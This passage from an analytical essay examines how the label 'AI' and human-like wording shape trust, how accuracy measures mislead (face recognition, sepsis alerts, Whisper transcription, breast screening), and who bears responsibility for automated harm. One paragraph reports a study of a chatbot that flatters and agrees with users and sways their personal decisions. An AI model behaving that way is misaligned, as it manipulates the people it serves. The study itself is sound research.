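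When asked which product they would trust for themselves, participants across two studies chose the human-like description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times. Chance could easily produce that 51% share. The human-like description also got 51% when participants were asked which product would give better output.

Some products did show a difference. In the first study, people chose the human-like description 57% of the time for the restaurant and trading apps, but only 43% of the time for two military drones. The second study gave each pair a different kind of human-like wording, and only one of its sixteen comparisons, for personal assistants, was statistically significant, which is about what chance would produce. In the pooled data from both studies, human-like wording still had an advantage for the restaurant and trading apps and for the assistants. Human-like wording may well help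 sell some everyday apps, but the evidence for any particular product is weak.

The forced choice does not measure how much people trusted either product. Several participants commented that they had picked the lesser of two evils. If human-like wording made people trust both products in a pair more, the split between them would not change. Wording also can't shift people's choices much when one product is far more popular, as in the first study, where 81% of participants preferred one shopping app to another.

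The experiment also did not test the AI label itself. Both descriptions of one drone called it "AI and ML-powered" (ML is machine learning), and names such as DermAI Scan, for a tool that diagnoses skin conditions, were the same in both versions.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, avoided the forced choice by asking people for their views before and after they read seven or eight pages of articles. The articles described either large language models or recommender systems, in human-like or plain language. One human-like article said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The 815 participants, all US residents, answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it,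 whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works and whether it is good for society.

Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence of little or no effect. For twelve of the thirteen measures, the evidence favoured no difference between the human-like and plain versions. For the thirteenth, it was inconclusive.

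A separate group of 97 people read articles warning about catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. One sitting was therefore enough to change some opinions, but this took a change in the articles' content. Hou and colleagues note that small effects could build up over years of reading, which their experiment could not measure. Their plain articles also still used the label "AI", in phrases such as "today's AI boom".

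### Does a chatbot lend credibility to other products?

Researchers do not seem to have tested the photo-sharpening example directly. The closest experiment is in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant next to a post. Some saw an assistant that only summarised the post, while others saw one that also tagged the topic and checked facts. If having several abilities makes an assistant seem generally intelligent, the one with three functions should have seemed more intelligent.

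People thought the three-function assistant was more versatile, but they did not reliably rate it as more intelligent. Those who thought it versatile also tended to think it intelligent, and those who thought it intelligent tended to find it more human-like and trust it more. These are only correlations, which general enthusiasm for technology could explain. The three functions also belonged to one assistant, whereas Bender and Hanna are concerned with separate products that share only a name.

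A direct test would need four groups. Half of the participants would use a good chatbot for ten minutes, and the other half would do a word puzzle. Everyone would then rate the same sharpened photographs. Within each half, some participants would read that "AI" had sharpened the photographs, and an equal number would read that "automated sharpening" had done so. If chatbots make other products more credible through the label "AI", using one should raise ratings of the "AI" tool more than ratings of the "automated" tool. If the ratings rose by 0.4 and 0.1 points respectively, for example, the label would account for 0.3 points of the "AI" tool's increase, and general goodwill towards software would account for the other 0.1.

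Such a difference between differences is hard to detect. The researchers would need almost 800 people in each group, or more than 3,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of finding one of 0.2 standard deviations. Many participants would also have used chatbots for years, so the experiment could measure only the effect of a fresh reminder.

### Do people then accept automated decisions?

The evidence so far gives little support to the idea that the label "AI" makes people accept automated decisions about others. Langer and colleagues asked people how well a system would do thirteen tasks, on a scale where 3 meant as well as a person. People rated "artificial intelligence" at about 3.8 for predicting the weather, but they were sceptical about the uses that worry Bender and Hanna. They rated it at about 2.6 for forecasting who will reoffend, which is one of Bender and Hanna's own examples, 2.1 for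 evaluating job interviews and 1.9 for diagnosing mental illness.

The label can also lower people's opinion of a product's output. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of UK adults, who considered content less accurate when it was labeled as AI-generated. A possible explanation is algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm's output less than a person's. The labels in this study described content rather than products for sale, and their wider effects were limited.

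Bender and Hanna's remark that lumping technologies together makes them seem "magical" has better support. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower artificial intelligence literacy predicts greater AI receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it, although most people predict the opposite. They argue that this is because such people are more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it does something that seems to require human qualities. The pattern differed for tasks that people do not consider distinctively human.

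Tully and colleagues suggest that companies could benefit from marketing to people who know less about AI and from keeping AI somewhat magical to them. The American Marketing Association's *Those who know less about AI are more likely to adopt it* (2025), a summary for marketers, warns that this may also lead customers to overestimate what AI can do. But Tully and colleagues compared people with different amounts of knowledge, so their result does not show what the label does. Being willing to use a product oneself is also different from agreeing that a welfare office should use it on somebody else.

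To test acceptance, researchers could describe a benefits office and ask participants how many of its next 100 applications it should let software decide without a caseworker. They would call the software "AI" for some participants and "an automated system" for others, and give its error rate to only half of each group. If the label made a difference only when the error rate was missing, publishing error rates would be a better remedy than changing the vocabulary. Adding the chatbot session from the photo experiment would test the whole chain from chatbot use to acceptance. Researchers could also recruit officials, because participants in the earlier experiments were members of the public, who rarely decide what a government buys.

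### Does plainer wording help readers?

Bender and Inie advise writers to describe what people use a system to do. They object to verbs of thought such as "understand", verbs of communication such as "ask" and "tell", and sentences that make the system the actor, such as "ChatGPT helps the students". They admit that the alternatives may feel awkward at first, but they expect people to pick up new habits of speech from one another.

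Their reason is that human-like wording "promotes misplaced trust, over-reliance, and dehumanization". Yet the 2024 experiment, which they both worked on, found no overall gain in trust. They also cite research showing that people associate "artificial intelligence" with high competence, but they don't mention that "computer" scored at least as high in Langer and colleagues' results.

Bender and Inie expect misleading descriptions to harm vulnerable people most. In the 2024 experiment, the effect of human-like wording did not depend on education, socio-economic status or knowledge of computers. Age made some difference to which product people trusted for themselves, but the pattern is hard to interpret. The 26 participants aged 61 to 65 preferred human-like descriptions, while the 37 older participants preferred plain ones.

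Plain wording also misled some readers. The plain description of Cameron, an email app, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching", and one participant wrote that they would trust it with their data "more than any AI". Another preferred a legal tool because they thought it didn't use neural networks, when the description had just called them "weighted networks". Inie and colleagues recognise this as a significant risk. These readers were wary of AI, and the new wording removed the word that would have alerted them. A description that uses the word "AI" and also names the task would avoid the problem, though Bender and Inie would probably dislike the compromise.

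Explicit warnings may have little effect once a person is talking to a chatbot. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real dilemma from their own lives with a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with them. A label saying only that it was AI made no measurable difference. Labels that warned about the flattery or its effects lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but hardly reduced the influence of the chatbot's advice, and people felt just as well understood. These results fit the idea that the ELIZA effect comes from the conversation and not from how the chatbot is described.

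All these experiments measured trust, opinions or influence, whereas Bender and Inie mainly want descriptions to be accurate. A better test of their advice would measure which mistakes readers expect the software to make. Researchers could tell some doctors that an AI assistant "listens to the consultation and writes it up", and tell others that a program turns a recording into a transcript and then generates a draft note from it. They could then give both groups a draft containing a finding that nobody mentioned in the consultation, and count how many doctors in each group noticed it.

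## How does naming the task change the test of whether a system works?

Bender's fourth question is how well the automation works in a particular use, and software rarely has a single accuracy figure that answers it. In the lawsuit that Robert Williams brought after his wrongful arrest in Detroit, the biometrics researcher Michael King cited tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which the best face recognition programs were up to 99.99% accurate, under ideal conditions and with a database of 12 million mugshots (*Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*, 2023). The *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union helped to bring for Williams, quotes Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, as saying that if officers relied on the technology alone to identify someone, "96 percent of the time it would misidentify".

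Both figures could be right, because NIST was testing software on clean photographs, while Craig was describing what would happen if detectives treated its output as the name of a suspect. An accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows the task, the setting (whose faces, which cameras, how rare the target is) and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Four ways to count mistakes

Different tasks need different measures. These four cover most of the cases below:

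| Measure | Formula | What it tells a user |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | false matches ÷ comparisons between photos of different people | How often the software pairs two strangers |
| Sensitivity | true cases flagged ÷ all true cases | What share of sick patients get an alert |
| Positive predictive value | true cases flagged ÷ all cases flagged | What share of alerts concern a sick patient |
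| Word error rate | (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the speech | How much correction a transcript needs |

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor measure of how well a system detects rare events. If 7% of hospital patients develop a disease, a program that never raises an alert is 93% accurate, but its sensitivity is zero because it detects none of the cases.

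Positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that have the condition, changes with how common the condition is, even if nothing else changes. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), half of them from women with cancer. With AI support they caught 284 of the 379 cancers, a sensitivity of 75%, and raised false alarms on 53 of the other 379 images, so 84% of the images they flagged showed cancer. If they performed equally well on 1,000 women in ordinary screening, six of whom had cancer, they would find four or five of the cancers and raise about 139 false alarms, and the positive predictive value would drop to about 3%.

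Radiologists perform differently in a study than in ordinary screening. In the ordinary screening programme, readers of these same images had caught only 61% of the cancers, but raised false alarms on fewer than 2% of the healthy women. In the study, without AI, they caught 81% and raised false alarms on 33%. People who know that many of the images show cancer seem to look at them differently. With AI support, readers in the study caught fewer cancers, 75%, but raised less than half as many false alarms. A hospital could not learn from such a test alone what effect the software would have in its own clinic.

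### One face matcher, two tasks

A phone with face unlock compares one face with one stored template. If the false match rate is one in a million, a stranger who picks up the phone has a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking it, which is good enough for most people. Biometric Update gives that rate as the default setting in NIST's one-to-one tests.

A police search runs the same comparison against every photo in a database, so at this rate a search of Michigan's 49 million photos produces the 49 or so false matches mentioned earlier. If the thief has no photo in the database, every match is wrong. If he has one and the software finds it, one of about 50 matches is right, a positive predictive value of about 2%.

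NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* sets out the general formula. For a false match rate FMR and a database of N photos, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When the false match rate (FMR) is tiny compared with 1/N, the chance of at least one false match is close to N × FMR. In an office with 100 staff photos, that chance is one in 10,000. With 49 million photos, the approximation no longer holds. N × FMR is then 49, which is the expected number of false matches, and the chance of at least one is practically 100%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a false match rate of about one in 4.9 billion, and a threshold that strict would also reject more true matches.

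The formula assumes that a search is a long series of separate comparisons. Most programs work this way, but some adjust their scores so that the size of the database makes no difference. The false match rate also differs between people. King quotes NIST's finding that false positive rates often vary between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. If a suspect's group accounted for 7 million of the 49 million photos and the software confused its members ten times as often, once in 100,000 comparisons, the search would yield 70 false matches from his own group and 42 from everyone else, or 112 instead of 49.

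The Michigan State Police had set up the system that led to Williams for what NIST's Grother calls "investigation", where a person reviews a list of candidates. He separates this from "lights out" identification, where the system accepts a result above a threshold as correct. The police ran a frame from a shop's video of a watch theft through two matching programs with no strict threshold, and each returned 243 photos, however weak the resemblance. Assuming nobody appeared twice on the same list, at least 242 photos on each were wrong. King adds that this arrangement always produces false candidates when the thief isn't in the database.

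Williams's photo was ninth on one list and missing from the other. It came from an expired driving licence, and his newer licence photo, also in the database, was on neither list. A third system, run by the FBI, returned no candidates. King estimated that the thief's face had 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Vendors had told him that below about 35 the risk of a false match rises significantly. A cap hid part of the face, and the analyst who ran the search rated the picture "poor". She could compare only five of thirteen facial features without noting an obstruction. Her supervisor received only the two pictures, not the lists, and approved the match four minutes later.

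The report to Detroit warned in capital letters that it was an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest. A detective showed a security contractor a line-up of six photos that included Williams's current licence photo. The contractor had seen the thief only in the same video. The detective then told the magistrate that face recognition had come back with "a hit". Williams spent about 30 hours in jail.

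King concludes that the software "did what it was configured to do", which was to list photos with some similarity to the frame. As the result moved from one office to the next, the task changed from listing lookalikes to naming a thief. NIST's tests could not have revealed this change, because they cover only the list. The Michigan State Police say that accuracy depends on both the algorithm and the human examiner, and that a 2018 NIST study got the best results from combining them. That is sensible, but testing the software and the examiner still leaves out the detective who reads their report.

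Detroit's settlement with Williams in June 2024 addressed that part. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* lists its terms, which bar police from arresting anyone based solely on a face recognition result or on a line-up that directly follows one. The problem persists elsewhere. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology by June 2026. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky has ruled that a match alone cannot justify an arrest.

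### A warning about sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic, which sells hospital record systems, offered a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes, and hundreds of hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them.

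With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, and 843 of those involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. It caught 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Epic had reported a different measure, the probability that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, where 0.5 is chance. Epic's figures were between 0.76 and 0.83, while Wong and colleagues got 0.63.

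Whether the model was useless depends on what it was for. If the task is to find patients whom doctors would otherwise treat late, the important group is the 183 flagged patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 alerts. If a nurse needs ten minutes to check an alert, the hospital uses more than six hours of nursing time for each such patient. Some hospitals might think that worthwhile, since sepsis kills. But that assumes nurses hurry to every alert, and they may not after checking 37 that changed nothing.

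The news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model, changing its definition of when sepsis begins and advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' records before using it. Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested the earlier version in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. It reached 0.87 on the same scale when they counted its risk scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and about chance level when they counted only those from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. They suspected that the model was partly picking up on what doctors had already ordered.

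So one model could look excellent at recognising sepsis and nearly worthless at warning of it. Developers usually test a model on examples they held back from training, which Bender describes as standard practice for showing that it works beyond its original data. That test wouldn't have exposed this problem, because the held-back records contain the same doctors' orders.

### Words that nobody said

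A transcription program can make serious errors that barely affect its score on the usual measure. OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser from 2022, sometimes adds whole sentences. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection that includes recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) summarises the result: about 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. Of these inventions, 38%, from roughly 50 clips, were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority. Koenecke and colleagues found more inventions in recordings with long pauses, so people who speak haltingly are more exposed to them.

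*Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) gives examples of sentences that Whisper invented when transcribing interviews. When a woman described her mother's death, Whisper added the sentence "My wife, whom I loved so much", in German. Another transcript ended with a credit for the subtitles, probably because Whisper had learned from subtitled video. Four of the sixteen transcripts contained an invented sentence.

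Word error rate obscures such additions because it gives every word the same weight. If a transcript of a 1,500-word consultation has 75 small mistakes, its word error rate is 5%. If the software also adds "She stopped taking her tablets yesterday", the six extra words raise the rate to only 5.4%. A rival program that drops 90 instances of "um" and "the" scores 6% and looks worse. That ranking is reasonable for podcast captions but should be reversed for a patient's record.

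Word error rate is undefined for audio without speech, because the formula divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero. Researchers instead play the software clips of noise or music and count how often it produces text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such clips. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9% for the same version on a different set of clips. Both tests used the same program for the same task, so most of the difference presumably comes from the sounds.

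Automatic transcription need not have this fault. Aparin and colleagues cut their figure to 27.3% by altering the program's internal signals, though the program then made slightly more errors on real speech. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer recognisers wrote text for 25% to 29% of noise-only files, while a system that learns to judge how uncertain the sound is did so for 4.5%.

Medical note-taking software transcribes speech and then generates a note from the transcript. Asgari and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked for a company that makes such a product, had doctors check 450 generated notes against the transcripts. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.5%) had no support in the transcript. Doctors judged 84 of those serious enough to affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The software also left out 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.5%),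 and 286 of those omissions were serious.

A doctor signs whole notes, and the 450 notes contained 84 serious inventions, nearly one for every five notes. Reporting an error in 1.5% of sentences makes the problem sound more tolerable. Serious omissions were more than three times as common and are harder to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong. The notes came from 18 different set-ups, some much better than others, so the average does not describe any one product.

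### Answers about the news

Testing generated answers usually takes human judges. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same set of questions about the news in May and June 2025. They rated about 2,700 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

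The 45% figure counts sourcing and accuracy problems alike, so it doesn't mean that AI gets the news wrong 45% of the time. Sourcing was the most common problem, with serious faults such as missing or misleading references in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including outdated or made-up details, affected 20%. A reader who always opens the linked article may lose little from an inaccurate summary but a lot from a false reference. The opposite is true for someone who reads only the answer.

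Gemini's answers had significant problems 76% of the time, more than double the share for any other assistant tested, mostly because of sourcing. The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since the assistants compete for their audience and use their journalism. The assistants were also already improving. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% in about half a year. The products have changed a great deal since then, so a measurement from mid-2025 is a poor guide to what an assistant does today, but a new test should still count sourcing and accuracy problems separately.

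### A success in breast screening

Breast cancer screening in Sweden normally requires two radiologists to read every mammogram. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this arrangement or to one with AI support. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it.

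The software automated two steps. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, it sorted mammograms by risk, sending low- and intermediate-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and it gave the radiologists decision support as they read. People still read every mammogram and decided whom to call back for more tests. On Parasuraman and colleagues' scale, the software had nearly full control over how many people read each mammogram but only advised on the diagnosis.

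*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews the trial's interim results, which covered the first 80,033 women. Radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and called back 2.2% of women, compared with 2.0%. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, and the radiologists using AI had 44% fewer readings to do. Calculating sensitivity also requires counting the cancers that screening missed, so the researchers had to wait for cancers that came to light between screenings. Those were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that chance could explain.

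From these figures, the positive predictive value of a recall was about 28% with AI and 26% without, so nearly three out of four recalled women did not have cancer. This is accepted because a recall leads to another scan or a biopsy and a week or two of worry. A much lower value might also be acceptable for a list that detectives treat only as leads, but none of these values would justify an arrest.

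The phrase "AI reads mammograms" would also describe software that replaces one of the radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared software with the first radiologist on images from 115,973 women. The software found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the radiologist 7.54, but the software would have recalled 6.5% of the women and the radiologist 5.5%. For every 1,000 women, that is about two more cancers and ten more recalls. A screening service with too few radiologists might accept that trade-off, while one with a long queue for follow-up scans might not.

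### Kinds of failure

Missing tests are a recurring theme in Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. They argue that critics of AI, as well as its sellers, tend to assume that products work. People debate whether a system is fair or explainable, or whether it might become too powerful, and skip the question of whether it does its job. To show how often it doesn't, they went through a public database of more than 800 incidents, kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 that involved a failure of the technology, and sorted them into four groups. The last column places this section's cases in them:

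| Group | Kinds of failure | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | The data have no plausible link to the target, or usable data do not exist | None |
| Engineering failures | Bad design, bad implementation (including too little testing), missing safety features | Epic's model; no check on the quality of Detroit's video frame; Whisper writing over silence |
| Failures after deployment | Changed conditions, deliberate attacks, uses that the designers did not plan for | Epic's model in Michigan; the blurred frame; long pauses in speech |
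| Communication failures | False or exaggerated claims, selling a product for an unsuitable purpose | Epic's published figures; the detective's "hit" |

They made only one of these placements themselves, putting Epic's model under implementation because its developers may not have tested it enough before hospitals used it. They mention Williams in their introduction but don't assign his case to a group. They classify their closest example, in which the Las Vegas police used unsuitable pictures in almost half of their face searches in one year, as a use that the designers failed to plan for. King thinks the software should have had a filter to reject such pictures, which would make the Detroit search an engineering failure as well. The detective's "hit" fits the last group only loosely, because that group is about developers and sellers misdescribing a product. Since most of the cases fit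 two groups, the scheme is more useful as a checklist of possible failures than for diagnosing a particular one.

In one of their examples, nobody asked for the positive predictive value. In 2015 ETS, the company behind an English test for British visas, used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take it. ETS classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office, which lacked the expertise to check the results, began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the tests ETS classed as invalid, between about 340 and 10,000 people were wrongly accused.

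Raji and colleagues say that we should weigh the costs and benefits of a product that works, but that a product that doesn't work shouldn't be on the market. This is convincing for the tasks they call impossible. There is no need to measure the error rate of software that claims to detect criminality from a face, because there is nothing in the picture for it to detect. The argument is less convincing for other tasks. When only one alert in 38 speeds up a patient's treatment, the result is poor, but a hospital still has to weigh that benefit against the nurses' time. Raji and colleagues concede that they have no precise definition of a working product. The verdict differs depending on whether a product is judged by its fitness for the intended use, the vendor's claims or the expectations of the people affected.

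### Prediction or hindsight?

Most of these cases were already known when Bender and Hanna's book came out, so they cannot count as successful forecasts. Someone who knows that Whisper invents sentences can easily write a task description that makes this failure look inevitable. It is fairer to ask what a buyer could have predicted from the task alone.

The number of false matches in a face search can largely be predicted in advance, because the calculation needs only the false match rate and the number of photos. In 2016, researchers at Georgetown warned about police searches of large state photo collections. Narayanan's 2019 talk was also useful for mammography. It classed diagnosis from scans as a perception task, a kind he thought could become accurate, six years before the Swedish trial reported its full results. The talk is less helpful for sepsis. A sepsis alert is a forecast, but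 not of the social kind he distrusted, and it can be checked against whether the patient develops sepsis.

The task types were least useful for transcription. A buyer who classes Whisper as a conversion tool will expect misheard words, like "hypertension" for "hypotension", and will test for those. But Whisper also invents sentences, because it writes a transcript by predicting one piece of text after another, much as a chatbot writes an answer. A buyer would need to know the technique to test for this, and a description by task leaves it out.

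A newsroom that knew the news assistants' type could correctly expect fluent answers with faults, but could not tell how many there would be. All four products had the same task and the same questions, but one gave more than twice as many bad answers as any of the others, so the newsroom could not have learned which one to avoid from a description of the task.

Naming the task helps people decide in advance what would count as passing. If a hospital had written down in 2018 that it wanted to warn staff about sepsis before they suspected it, the hospital would have known not to count alerts that arrived after staff had started antibiotics as successes. It still could not have known that the model would miss two-thirds of the cases.

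## Who is responsible when an automated system does harm?

After a harmful mistake, an organisation may explain that "the AI decided". That explanation leaves out the company that built the software, the manager who bought it, whoever set the cut-off and the employee who approved the result. It also gives the injured person nobody to complain to. In her 2023 testimony, Bender made the same objection to stories about malevolent thinking machines, which she said "locate the potential for harm in the technology itself".

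A customer who says "The computer refused my card" is using a convenient phrase, and everyone knows that a bank owns the computer. The same explanation becomes an evasion when the bank's own staff give it as the reason for the refusal.

### How responsibility goes missing

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explained in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) why it is hard to hold anyone to account for harm done through computers. She described four barriers:

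- Many people contribute to a system, and often none of them causes the harm alone. The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several died. Its makers had reused code from older machines but left out the hardware that had prevented overdoses on them, and hospital staff had grown used to carrying on after unexplained error messages.
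- Programmers regard some bugs as unavoidable, so a harmful bug can pass for bad luck. One fault in the Therac-25 appeared only when an operator corrected a setting within about eight seconds. Few testers would have found it, but managers had chosen to rely on software alone to keep patients safe.
- People use the computer as a scapegoat. After the British government abandoned the A-level grades of 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results. The algorithm had done what the exam regulator designed it to do, and the regulator was following ministers' instructions to prevent grade inflation.
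- Software companies claim the rights of owners without the liabilities. A typical licence forbids the customer to inspect or alter the program and supplies it "as is". A clinic that buys transcription software on these terms bears the cost of errors in a program that it may not open.

When an automated system does harm, the people responsible may escape blame while someone else receives it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator can protect the system and its makers by taking the blame for events over which he or she had little control, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators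 took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it meant only that the system had sent the command to close it.

Responsibility was less clear-cut when a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software detected her more than five seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her, and Uber's engineers had set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off whenever the computer was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She neglected her job, so she was not simply a scapegoat, but people are bad at watching a road for hours in case software fails, which is what the job required.

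### Seven questions about a hiring program

Bender's seven questions are a way around these barriers, and a lawsuit over hiring software shows how far they help. Workday sells software that thousands of employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in federal court in California in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday and every application had failed. He alleges that the screening discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

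Mobley's case concerns the step between an application and a first interview. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., when a recruiter was unlikely to be reading applications. But the timing alone doesn't show which task was automated. The software could have applied a fixed rule set by the employer, such as a required degree, or it could have scored how well he suited the job. Workday's share of the decision would be much larger if the software scored him.

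Employers automate the screening of job applications because they receive more than their staff can read, and Workday automates it to have a product it can sell to all of them. A biased scoring method could reject Mobley at every firm that uses it, whereas a prejudiced recruiter can reject him at one.

The employers benefit by saving time, and Workday by earning fees. Some applicants might benefit too, if the software ignores a name or an accent that a recruiter would have held against them, but only measurement can show whether this happens.

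How well the screening works depends on which result one checks. An employer wants the people it hires to do well, but it never learns how those it rejected would have done, just as a lender never learns which of the applicants it refused would have been good customers. Discrimination law concerns how different groups fare. Suppose 300 white and 100 Black people apply for a job, and the software passes 120 of the white applicants (40%) and 20 of the Black applicants (20%). Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's, here 32%, is a sign of possible discrimination. Applicants cannot do this calculation themselves because Workday and its customers hold the figures.

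It is hard for one applicant to find out who is being harmed and what recourse they need. Workday told the court that employers had used its tools to reject 1.1 billion applications since September 2020. At that scale a fault could affect many people, though the figure doesn't show that there is one. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the age discrimination claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over can join. A group can obtain evidence that no single applicant could afford to seek. People with such complaints now depend more on private lawsuits, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results.

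When Workday asked the court to dismiss the case in July 2024, the main dispute was over who was accountable for the system. The statutes cover employers, employment agencies and their agents, and Workday argued that a software supplier is none of these. Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, but held that it could be the employers' agent if they had delegated to it the traditional job of screening out candidates. A spreadsheet supplier would not be an agent just because an employer used the spreadsheet to sort applicants. She wrote that treating software and human decision-makers differently could "gut anti-discrimination laws". The employers are still responsible for their own hiring, although Mobley did not sue them.

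The easiest question is which existing laws apply. The Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 apply to an employer's screening method whatever the employer calls it. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests. The ruling did not depend on whether the company intended to discriminate, because the requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and had not been shown to relate to the jobs. A program that scores résumés can be challenged on the same grounds.

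Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination and kept the claim about unequal results. The 2024 and 2025 rulings allowed the case to proceed but did not decide whether the software discriminates. The age claim also has a weakness unrelated to the software, since two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held that the age discrimination act does not let job applicants sue over unequal results.

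The questions replace "Did the AI discriminate?" with a search for particular records, such as the criteria each employer set, the scores Workday's software produced and the pass rates by age. Asking them does not prove Mobley's case.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Pentagon was then in a public dispute with the AI company Anthropic, and reporters had revealed that the US military used Anthropic's large language model Claude. Many people asked whether Claude had chosen the school.

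Kevin Baker argued in a *Guardian* essay that March that this was the wrong question. In the extract published by Longreads, he notes that the school was in Iranian business listings and on Google Maps, but writes that "Nobody searched." Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, similarly cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who blamed the analysts who build target lists in advance. According to these sources, the analysts missed public information about the school or failed to put it in the database, and did not notice new walls and a separate entrance in satellite pictures.

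The records had been wrong for years. According to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), the school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base, and its building belonged to the base until it was converted more than a decade ago. An analyst noticed the change in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a *Los Angeles Times* investigation. But the analyst flagged it in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards but never updated the database.

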